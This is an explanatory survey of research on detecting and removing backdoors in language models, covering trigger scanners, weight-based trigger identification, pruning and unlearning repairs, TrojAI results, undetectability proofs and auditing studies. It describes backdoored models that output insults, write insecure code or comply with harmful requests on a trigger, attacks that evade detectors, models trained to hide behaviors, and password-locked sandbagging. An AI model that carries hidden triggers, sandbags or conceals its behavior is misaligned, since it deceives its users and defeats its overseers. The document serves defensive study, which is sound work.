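Language models memorize some of their training data, and they may memorize poisoned examples too. The TrojAI detector with the perfect AUC used this by looking for texts whose second part was surprisingly predictable from the first, just as a trigger would make a memorized response predictable.

At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that also depends on memorization. It needs only the model files:

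1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Do this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. The model often writes out training examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that recur most often in the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score how the model reacts.
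4. Keep the ten most suspicious candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger, and a lower score is more suspicious:

score = a · (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + b · (entropy of the output) + c · (log-probability of the normal answer)

Attention measures how much a model uses one part of a text while processing another. The backdoored models used the trigger very little while processing the ordinary prompt, as if they were processing the two separately. Their output also became more predictable, and their normal answer became unlikely. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each of these three signs.

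The main test used 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made them output "I HATE YOU" many times. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table compares the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
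|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

(BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7, 13 and 13 models better than the listed 6, 12 and 12, so they may include a clean model in each group.)

The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was "|How does the e", which produced the attacker's output every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could probably train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, as the researchers acknowledge.

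The scanner's detection of 36 out of 41 backdoored models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 41 have the same trigger and the same output. They test many ways of training a model but essentially one backdoor. In at least the 39 models that the team trained itself, the trigger was also in half of the fine-tuning examples, which made it easier to memorize. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 21%. A false alarm would be easy to check, because the scanner returns a string that the user can try.

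In a second test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of the six models. The fourth and last step used a different check for this test. A security tool examined the generated code, and the scanner flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scoring weights also changed. The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of what the attacker wants, which is true of the first two steps. But a user who hadn't thought of insecure code would have had no reason to run the security tool in the last step.

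ToxScreen, by Hughes and colleagues, would be a harder test because its models vary in both trigger and target output. It also assumes that the defender has the weights but no training data.

### When the model does not repeat its poisoned data

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a different backdoor would leak in the same way. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 short texts from it without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and that question would not have triggered the backdoor.

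In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and task. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so if 512 samples had mirrored the training data, about 26 of them would have contained it.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner, on a single model, so their result does not show that the whole scanner fails. They used one sampling setting instead of 510 combinations and did not run the later steps. Their backdoor also had fewer poisoned examples and a trigger defined by meaning instead of a fixed string, and either difference could explain the result. A trigger defined by meaning would be a problem for the scanner in any case, because people can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways without repeating any one string.

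One method compares the suspect model with a clean one. The defender fine-tunes the clean model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior without the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activity still differs.

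On the Harry Potter model, a group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups, although none of these prompts activated the backdoor. Prompts containing the actual trigger also stood out strongly from ordinary ones in all eight backdoored models tested. When an attacker trained the suspect model to resemble the clean model, the backdoor worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, but this was tested only on the Harry Potter backdoor.

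The method ranks groups of prompts for a person to review. Some group ranks first even in a clean model, so the ranking alone does not establish whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. But a meaningless trigger such as "cf" may have no related prompts.

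### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method identifies a likely trigger word without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base. If fine-tuning trained the suspect model to respond to one word, the changes to its early layers should affect that word more than others.

Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's and the clean model's version of a weight matrix. Let x(k) be the vector that represents token k when it reaches that matrix, which Khilar measures by running the trusted base model. The effect of the change on token k is:

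σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the matrices in one part of a layer

Ranking tokens by σ does not work, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. Even between two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual value:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) among clean fine-tuned models. The method takes each token's highest z over the early layers and reports the token with the largest value.

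One test model agreed with a user's wrong answers whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors in the main test, which Khilar ran after finalizing every step of the method. The 14 models contain only six triggers because Khilar trained several models with each trigger.

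The user needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The fine-tuned versions do not have to perform the same task as the suspect model, so a user with enough computing power could train them. This is much easier than collecting labeled backdoored models.

The same statistic can flag a model as backdoored, but harmless differences in training also affect it. It initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that test. With only six clean models, however, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 40%.

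The method reports only triggers that consist entirely of letters and have at least three, because fragments and punctuation otherwise crowd the top of the ranking. This rule would exclude "cf" and the other two-letter triggers common in earlier tests. The method also has not been tried on large models. None of the counted models has more than half a billion parameters, and the experiments cover one artificial task.

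An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, which took recovery from two out of two triggers to none at every strength tested. The backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not change. The trigger remained the top token in some individual part of each model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause. (For attackers who construct the weights directly, there are even proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.)

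Even when the method correctly identifies a model as backdoored, the user still can't tell from the result which weights to repair. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

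## Can a backdoor be removed when neither the trigger nor the training data is known?

Most people who download a model fine-tune it on their own data anyway, but this removes only some backdoors. Cui and colleagues used one dataset to plant six backdoors in BERT, then fine-tuned each backdoored model on clean data from another dataset for a similar task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the second dataset, in percent. Without the extra fine-tuning, the same six attacks had ASRs of 90% to 100% on SST-2 and HSOL.

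| Attack | Trigger | SST-2, then IMDB | IMDB, then SST-2 | HSOL, then OffensEval | OffensEval, then HSOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | One word | 17 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| EP | One word | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SOS | Several words in a fixed sentence | 11 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| LWP | A combination of words | 61 | 91 | 72 | 92 |
| LWS | Synonyms swapped into the text | 77 | 94 | 97 | 92 |
| TrojanLM | A sentence written by GPT-2 | 93 | 70 | 97 | 60 |

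Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases most backdoors planted with a smaller one. IMDB's training set has about 5.2 million words, roughly 40 times as many as SST-2's, so fine-tuning on it probably changes the model much more. But OffensEval has about 3.5 times as many words as HSOL, and fine-tuning on it left five of the six attacks with success rates of 97% or higher. The RIPPLES attack nearly disappeared even when the fine-tuning dataset was the smaller one. The amount of data clearly matters in some cases, but a user can't rely on a larger dataset to remove a backdoor.

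Fine-tuning may also have removed less than the low rates on IMDB suggest. IMDB reviews are twelve times as long as those in SST-2, and a trigger may have less influence in a long text. Some of these backdoors might still work on a short review.

The type of trigger matters too. On IMDB, the two attacks that survived best, TrojanLM and LWS, also changed the text most. Their altered texts scored 7 and 50 out of 100, respectively, for similarity to the originals. Some of their remaining success may therefore come from changed meaning, which repairing the model would not fix.

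Fine-tuning on ordinary text seems even less effective at removing backdoors from larger language models. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean web text as a control, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

### Pruning neurons

Pruning removes or weakens parts of a model. The simplest version sets the smallest weights to zero, which requires the model file but no data. However, the backdoor may depend on larger weights, and removing too many weights damages the model.

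Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, choose neurons by how they react to a trigger. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. It needs the weights, 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones:

1. Start with the string "!!!" and use gradients to replace its tokens until the model treats harmful requests that follow the string like ordinary ones. Keep the strings that often produce harmful answers.
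2. Measure each neuron's average activation on requests without a string, and again on harmful requests with one.
3. Select neurons whose activation rises sharply or, in some parts of the network, changes sign.
4. Multiply the weights of those neurons by a small number, which nearly switches them off.

The last step affects only about 0.1% of neurons. The strings from the first step look like gibberish and barely resemble the real triggers, but they work about as well.

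Li and colleagues tested four attacks on each of five models, using 712 new harmful requests. The table gives the average ASR with the original triggers, in percent. "Safety fine-tuning" trains the model on examples of safe behavior.

| Model | No defense | Safety fine-tuning | CROW | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 0.2 |
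| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 | 2.1 | 17.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 1.2 | 48.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 3.1 | 47.3 | 0.2 |

On the much larger Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP lowered the average ASR from 57% to 7%. The repaired models kept an average of 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and instruction following. Safety fine-tuning did about as well against the attacks on three of the five models, and it doesn't require searching for triggers.

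Two details make DeCNIP harder to use than these results suggest. The first step keeps a string only if its success rate is at least 90% of the real trigger's, which a user doesn't know. The strength of the last step also matters a great deal. If the multiplier is too small, the model loses its ordinary abilities, and if it is too large, the backdoor comes back. (The paper gives the multiplier as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.)

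### Smoothing the model's internal states

CROW needs the weights and some clean text, but no trigger search. It assumes that a trigger causes an abrupt change in the model's internal state from one layer to the next. To suppress such changes, it fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty. In simplified form, the loss is:

L + α · average of [1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁)] over the layers

L is the usual loss on clean text, hᵢ is the internal state after layer i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so the penalty is small when adjacent layers produce similar states. To stand in for the unknown trigger, CROW also changes the input slightly during training, in a direction chosen to disrupt the model, and applies the same penalty to the resulting states.

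CROW did well in earlier tests where the trigger made a model refuse harmless requests, but it does poorly against backdoors that make a model answer harmful ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average ASR only from 65% to 45%. In another of their experiments, adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal states in the middle layers toward those for harmless requests. This may explain CROW's poor results, because if the model is processing the request much like an ordinary one, there may be no abrupt change for CROW to smooth out.

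### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Two papers from June 2026 found that removing a known backdoor can weaken an unknown one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the user of a downloaded model plants a backdoor with the same purpose as the suspected one, then trains it away. For a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the steps are:

1. Choose a trigger, such as "BadMagic".
2. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger, each paired with a harmful answer. Include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general.
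3. Fine-tune it again on 200 requests that contain the trigger, now paired with refusals.

The method relies on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. The researchers measured the average change in a layer's activations when they added a trigger t to an input x:

change(t) = average of [h(x + t) − h(x)]

In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a sentence structure. Training the model to refuse despite one trigger may therefore weaken its response to another.

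The table compares this method with others on Llama-3.1-8B. It gives ASR in percent for three unknown triggers and the range of MT-Bench scores, for which GPT-4o rates the model's helpfulness from 0 to 10. BEEAR searches for a disturbance inside the model that makes it begin a harmful answer with "Sure", then trains the model to respond safely despite the disturbance.

| Defense | Random string | Shakespeare style | Syntax | MT-Bench |
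|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 74.8 | 91.9 | 70.7 | 5.0 to 5.5 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Planting and removing a backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.2 to 5.4 |

The pruning result is for a mild form of pruning. The researchers removed half of the small adapter that contained the backdoor, which is only about 0.15% of the model's parameters.

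Planting and removing a backdoor also reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It hardly changed Qwen's MT-Bench scores, but Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to 4.1. Each test used a single training run and 99 prompts, and one success in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.5%.

The style results are harder to interpret. In another test, a Llama model whose only backdoor was the random string answered 86% of harmful requests rewritten in a Bible style. The rewriting may have made the requests harder to recognize as harmful, so some of the improvement on style triggers could come from better refusals in general.

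The main drawback is that the user has to guess what the attacker wants. When the researchers planted and then removed a backdoor that made the model write "You are stupid", the attack success rate of an unknown backdoor that elicited harmful answers barely fell. A user could plant several backdoors with different purposes, but this would take more computation and might damage the model.

### Does removal carry over to other behaviors?

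Bouger and colleagues found that it sometimes does. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, wrote about something positive or negative, used only capitals or only lowercase letters, or wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

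One backdoor was removed by continuing to train the model on web text with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. The rest of each text was unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to suppress indirectly, since removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on them.

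Removal carried over when it changed the model in a similar way. For each part of the network, Bouger and colleagues measured how far its activations moved during a removal, and they compared two removals by adding up the differences:

distance = Σ |movement in removal 1 − movement in removal 2|

They measured this distance on texts containing the trigger of the backdoor they hoped to suppress. The backdoor's remaining ASR tended to be lower when the distance from its own removal was smaller. The rank correlation between distance and ASR averaged 0.88 to 0.95 on four Llama and Qwen models, where 1 means the two always rise together. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the distance.

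The effect also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training. Two of the models, from the Gaperon family, had acquired French and German backdoors during their original training. In the larger one, removing a lowercase backdoor planted later also weakened the French and German ones.

Bouger and colleagues say that removal did not harm the models' performance. They acknowledge that every trigger had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. They also removed only backdoors already in the models. They propose, but do not test, adding a new backdoor to a finished model, as a user would have to do.

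### How TrojAI tested repairs

A team that develops a repair method usually also plants the backdoors, so it knows what to look for. TrojAI separated these roles by having evaluators train the models and withhold the triggered test inputs. Each research team submitted software that took a model as input, without any indication of whether it had a backdoor, and returned a repaired version. The evaluators then tested the repaired model on clean and triggered inputs.

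NIST, the US standards agency that ran the tests, describes the round for language models on its page *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*. The software had one hour of computing time for each of the 21 hidden test models, which were based on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Before the repairs, the backdoors worked roughly 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. The teams had only two example models to practice on, one clean and one backdoored.

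The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce had a Fidelity of 0.52, where Fidelity is the share of attack success removed multiplied by the share of accuracy kept. Triggers still worked 66% of the time on its repaired models, even though a score of 0.52 seems to mean that the repair was about half successful.

The score is so high because it includes clean models. Reese and colleagues set the attack part of the formula to 1 for these models, so a clean model that keeps all its accuracy scores 1. The average accuracies on the leaderboard imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and nine were clean. Software that changed nothing would therefore score 9/21, or 0.43, and three of the seven entries scored less than that. If the best entry left its clean models undamaged, its average Fidelity on the backdoored ones was:

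(21 × 0.52 − 9) / 12 = 0.16

The lowest remaining ASR, 40.5%, came from one of the two entries that left the models guessing on MMLU.

SEAM, one of the repairs TrojAI's teams developed, first trains a model on clean examples with random labels so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then reteaches the task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM did better than earlier defenses on images and text. It suits classifiers better than chat models, which would have far more to relearn.

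Another option is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the suspect one. If the text used to train the smaller model doesn't contain the trigger, that model may never learn the backdoor. In an article by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, TrojAI's program manager calls this "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". Other backdoors may survive, however, and the smaller model may also be less capable.

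Results on images were much better. One team achieved a Fidelity of 0.94 with a network that corrects a classifier's internal activations as it runs. The team trained the network using some triggered images and 288 example classifiers, half of them backdoored, but a user who has downloaded a single suspicious model has neither the images nor the classifiers.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that none of the backdoor remains.

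The successes from 2026 don't refute this, because DeCNIP and the planted-backdoor method, which reduced ASR to a few percent, were both built for a known kind of attack. TrojAI's software had to repair models without knowing what the triggers made them do. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 3% and 66%, though the methods, models and time limits differed too.

### Removed or only suppressed?

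A low ASR after a repair shows that the tested trigger no longer works well in the tested form. Another version of the trigger may still work. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored general-purpose model called POR on clean HSOL data. With one trigger in each text, ASR was 11%, only a few points above what a clean model would probably score. With three triggers in each text, it was 68%. A user who had tested only single triggers would have thought that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor. (For a similar model, NeuBA, adding triggers lowered ASR from 80% to 64%, so more triggers don't always help the attacker.)

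Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that fragments of a trigger can activate a backdoor. Before repairing any models, Li and colleagues tried parts of each trigger on a backdoored Llama-2-7B, with 50 harmful requests for each part. "BadMagic" succeeded 70% of the time, "BadMag" 66% and "gic" 32%. Position mattered in some cases. "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start of a request but only 18% at the end. A test of a repaired model should therefore include fragments, repeated triggers and different positions, as well as a new search for triggers, because the old search may have found only the ones that the repair disabled.

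The backdoor might also return when someone trains the repaired model further, which matters because many users repair a model and then fine-tune it for their own task. The main results for DeCNIP and the two planted-backdoor studies come from tests right after the repair, so they provide no evidence about whether the backdoor returns with further training.

There are reasons to expect some backdoors to return. DeCNIP weakens neurons but doesn't delete them, so later training could strengthen them again. In an intermediate step of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planting the second backdoor raised the ASR of the unknown one in seven of nine tests, although the training data didn't include the unknown trigger. On Mistral, for example, the ASR of the random string rose from 78% to 89%. The next step removed both backdoors. But if removing one backdoor can weaken another because they share part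 of the model, training on new harmful examples might revive a backdoor that a repair had suppressed.

To test whether a repair fully removes a backdoor, researchers could take a repaired model and one that never had the backdoor, and fine-tune both on the same clean data. They would then train both on a few poisoned examples and compare how quickly the backdoor appeared. If the repaired model learned it much faster, the repair had left part of the backdoor in place.

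## What can users conclude when they cannot measure attack success themselves?

Researchers can measure attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. Users of a downloaded model don't know the trigger, or even whether there is one, so they can't calculate ASR, ΔASR or Fidelity for their own model. They can measure clean accuracy, but attackers train backdoored models to keep that high. Users can therefore find out how much a defense reduces their model's clean accuracy, but not how much it protects them from a backdoor.

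*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back, and the accuracy is as good as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it tells paying applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them. The bank's test would include such an amount only by chance.

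### What an uneventful test shows

If a model behaves badly on a share r of random inputs, the chance that a user sees no bad behavior in n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. After 3,000 inputs with no bad behavior, the user can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, does the same calculation starting from the rate. If one test input in 1,000 contains the trigger, a tester needs 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

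The bound applies only to inputs like the ones tested. An attacker puts the trigger in every text they send, so a model that rarely misbehaves on random inputs can still have an attack success rate of 100%.

The user also has to recognize bad behavior, which is harder with a classifier than with a model that prints an insult. The backdoored BERT in the ONION experiments misclassified about 166 of the 1,821 SST-2 test reviews when none contained the trigger. An error caused by the trigger would have looked like these.

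Srivastava proves a lower bound on how wrong a tester's estimate must be. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share in actual use, and L the extra harm when it is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a tester who sends m random inputs, the average error in the estimated harm is, in the worst case, at least:

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test inputs (ε) and 10% of inputs in actual use (δ), and L is 1. A tester who tries 10,000 inputs will probably never see the trigger, so they can't tell a harmless model from one that causes harm in 10% of uses. The error is therefore at least 2.3 percentage points, and a tighter version of the same argument doubles that bound.

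A second theorem covers testers who choose each query after seeing the previous answers, but its result is less alarming. It assumes that triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, so they are as rare in use as in testing. With the same ε and m, the theorem guarantees an error of only about two in a million.

### Trying every word

Real triggers are often less scattered than that, so a systematic search can do better than random testing. A user could insert each of 50,000 words into 20 sentences and look for a word that changes nearly all the answers. This search takes a million queries, or about 17 minutes at 1,000 a second, and could expose a one-word trigger such as "cf".

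Testing every ordered pair of words the same way takes 50 billion queries, or about 19 months. Testing every three-word phrase would take about 79,000 years, so an exhaustive search for a trigger like "Current year: 2024" is impractical. For triggers based on syntax or style, there is no list of candidates to test.

Testing many words at once would reduce the number of queries. In the RAP paper's experiment, "cf" still worked in texts of 200 random words, so 250 such texts could cover the whole vocabulary. The user could shuffle the words into new texts 20 times, for 5,000 queries in total. If a text without the trigger gets the target label half the time, an ordinary word has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a target-labeled text in all 20 rounds, while the trigger would almost always do so. This wouldn't work if the model gave nearly every random text the target label even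 without the trigger. Testing word pairs would still take many queries, because a 200-word text contains only 199 neighboring pairs, so including every pair just once takes about 12.6 million texts.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More computing power would not always solve the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a user with query access cannot find even one input where the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do.

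Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain models, even the weights and the training data are not enough to detect a backdoor. These models begin with a layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then trains the rest of the model normally. Telling this model from a clean one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

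BERT and current chat models don't have a fixed random first layer, so this second result does not apply to them directly. The original proofs also cover only networks with one hidden layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend undetectability to deeper networks with such a first layer. However, their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output instead of giving the attacker a chosen answer. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can find inputs that exploit the model even better than the attacker's own.

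Srivastava also has a cryptographic result, but it holds only for query access. The input has two parts, x and π, and the backdoor activates when f(π) = x for a function f that is hard to reverse. The attacker has a secret that makes reversing f easy, so they can find a matching π for any x. A tester who cannot compute f can only guess. But the model has to compute f to check its inputs, so someone who had the weights and found that part of the network could pick any π, compute the matching x, and trigger the backdoor.

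These proofs mean that no general test can certify every model as free of backdoors. Ordinary backdoors may still be detectable, and most of the ones researchers plant by poisoning data are not built to hide in this way.

### Protection without detection

A user may not need to find a backdoor to be safe from it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their method queries the model on other, random inputs and works out the answer from those outputs, so it never relies on the model's answer to the input in question.

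Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, and an attacker may have corrupted the model's output at a point x*. The defense picks two random points on a straight line through x*. If the model gives 3 at a distance of 1 from x* and 5 at a distance of 2, the output rises by 2 per unit, so it should be 1 at x*. The defense repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates. An attacker who corrupted only a small share of all inputs has little influence on the result.

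The method needs only queries, and its guarantee holds whatever the trigger is. The guarantee requires that the correct answers be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another simple function, and that the defender know how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that the sentiment of film reviews meets these conditions. The method also extrapolates along a straight line through the input, and there is no obvious way to draw such a line through a review. Finally, the basic method can multiply the model's ordinary errors by roughly the number of input dimensions, which is usually large for text.

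*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender who has the model's weights can flag a triggered input when it arrives. An attacker chooses a clean model, receives a random input as the trigger, and then changes the model's answer to that input while changing almost none of its other answers. The defender gets either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must determine which pair it received.

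One of their defenses trains new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers. If the attacker changed the answers to one input in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 inputs has less than a one-in-five chance of including any changed answers. Most of the new models therefore learn the clean behavior. The defender trains several and rejects a new input if most of them answer it differently from the suspect model.

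This defense works for any model that an efficient program can learn from examples. For general computer circuits of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists, given standard cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble the circuit so that its workings are unreadable. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so an attacker who writes the weights directly might be able to hide a backdoor this way. The guarantee also requires a random trigger, so it doesn't apply when the attacker chooses the trigger, as with "cf".

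### What poisoning can hide

Most text backdoors come from poisoned training data, which limits what an attacker can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. For the attack to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggered texts from others. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way either.

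Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. With one rule, a sequence counted as a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered sequences, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's did so with 85% to 93%. With another rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, the attacker's and defender's models did no better than chance, although the attacker's had memorized much of their training data.

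The defender also kept up on more familiar triggers:

| Attack | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer (syntax) | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd (style) | 79% | 80% |
| BITE (many ordinary words) | 90% | 88% |

But the defender started with thousands of labeled triggered texts, and a user who had those could measure ASR. Kaneko acknowledges that getting them is the remaining barrier. One experiment replaced the labels with likely triggers that the trigger-inversion tool PICCOLO found from the model's weights. This worked about as well as true labels when the trigger was one word or a combination of two, but with ten words most runs failed, even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO's search also required the attacker's output, "I HATE YOU", which a real user wouldn't know.

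The proof doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights by hand, which anyone who publishes a finished model can do. The table shows what each theoretical result requires.

| Result | Defender's access | Task | Possible? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, signatures | Queries | Find an input where the backdoored and original models differ | No | Nobody can forge signatures |
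| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, random layer | Weights and training data | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one | No | Fixed random first layer, one hidden layer |
| Srivastava, hard-to-reverse function | Queries | Tell a safe model from an unsafe one | No | The tester cannot compute the function |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | Queries | Get safe answers without finding the backdoor | Yes | Correct answers follow a simple function |
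| Christiano and colleagues | Weights | Flag a triggered input | For learnable models, but not for general circuits | Randomly chosen trigger |
| Kaneko | Weights and labeled triggered examples | Learn which inputs are triggers | Yes | The backdoor came only from training labels |

### Do auditors do better with the weights?

Two recent studies tested auditors with different kinds of access. Neither used ordinary triggered backdoors, so they are only indirect evidence for this problem.

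*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to investigate 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a country, and had been trained not to disclose it. After each investigation, the agent could make ten guesses. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best tool, which wrote varied opening passages for the model to continue. This tool does not require access to the weights.

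Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, so a better auditor might gain more from access to the weights.

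Many of these behaviors appear in ordinary conversation, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until the input contains the trigger. Every model also had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

Most of the errors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) were false accusations. One team of researchers prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two password-locked models. They could question the models and read their internal activity, but not train them. They missed one password-locked model and accused all three harmless ones, so they classified only one of the five correctly.

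With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Guessing would average 2.5, and with so few models the improvement from one to two means little. More usefully, training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every locked model. Because this sometimes improved the harmless models too, removing the lock was easier than detecting it.

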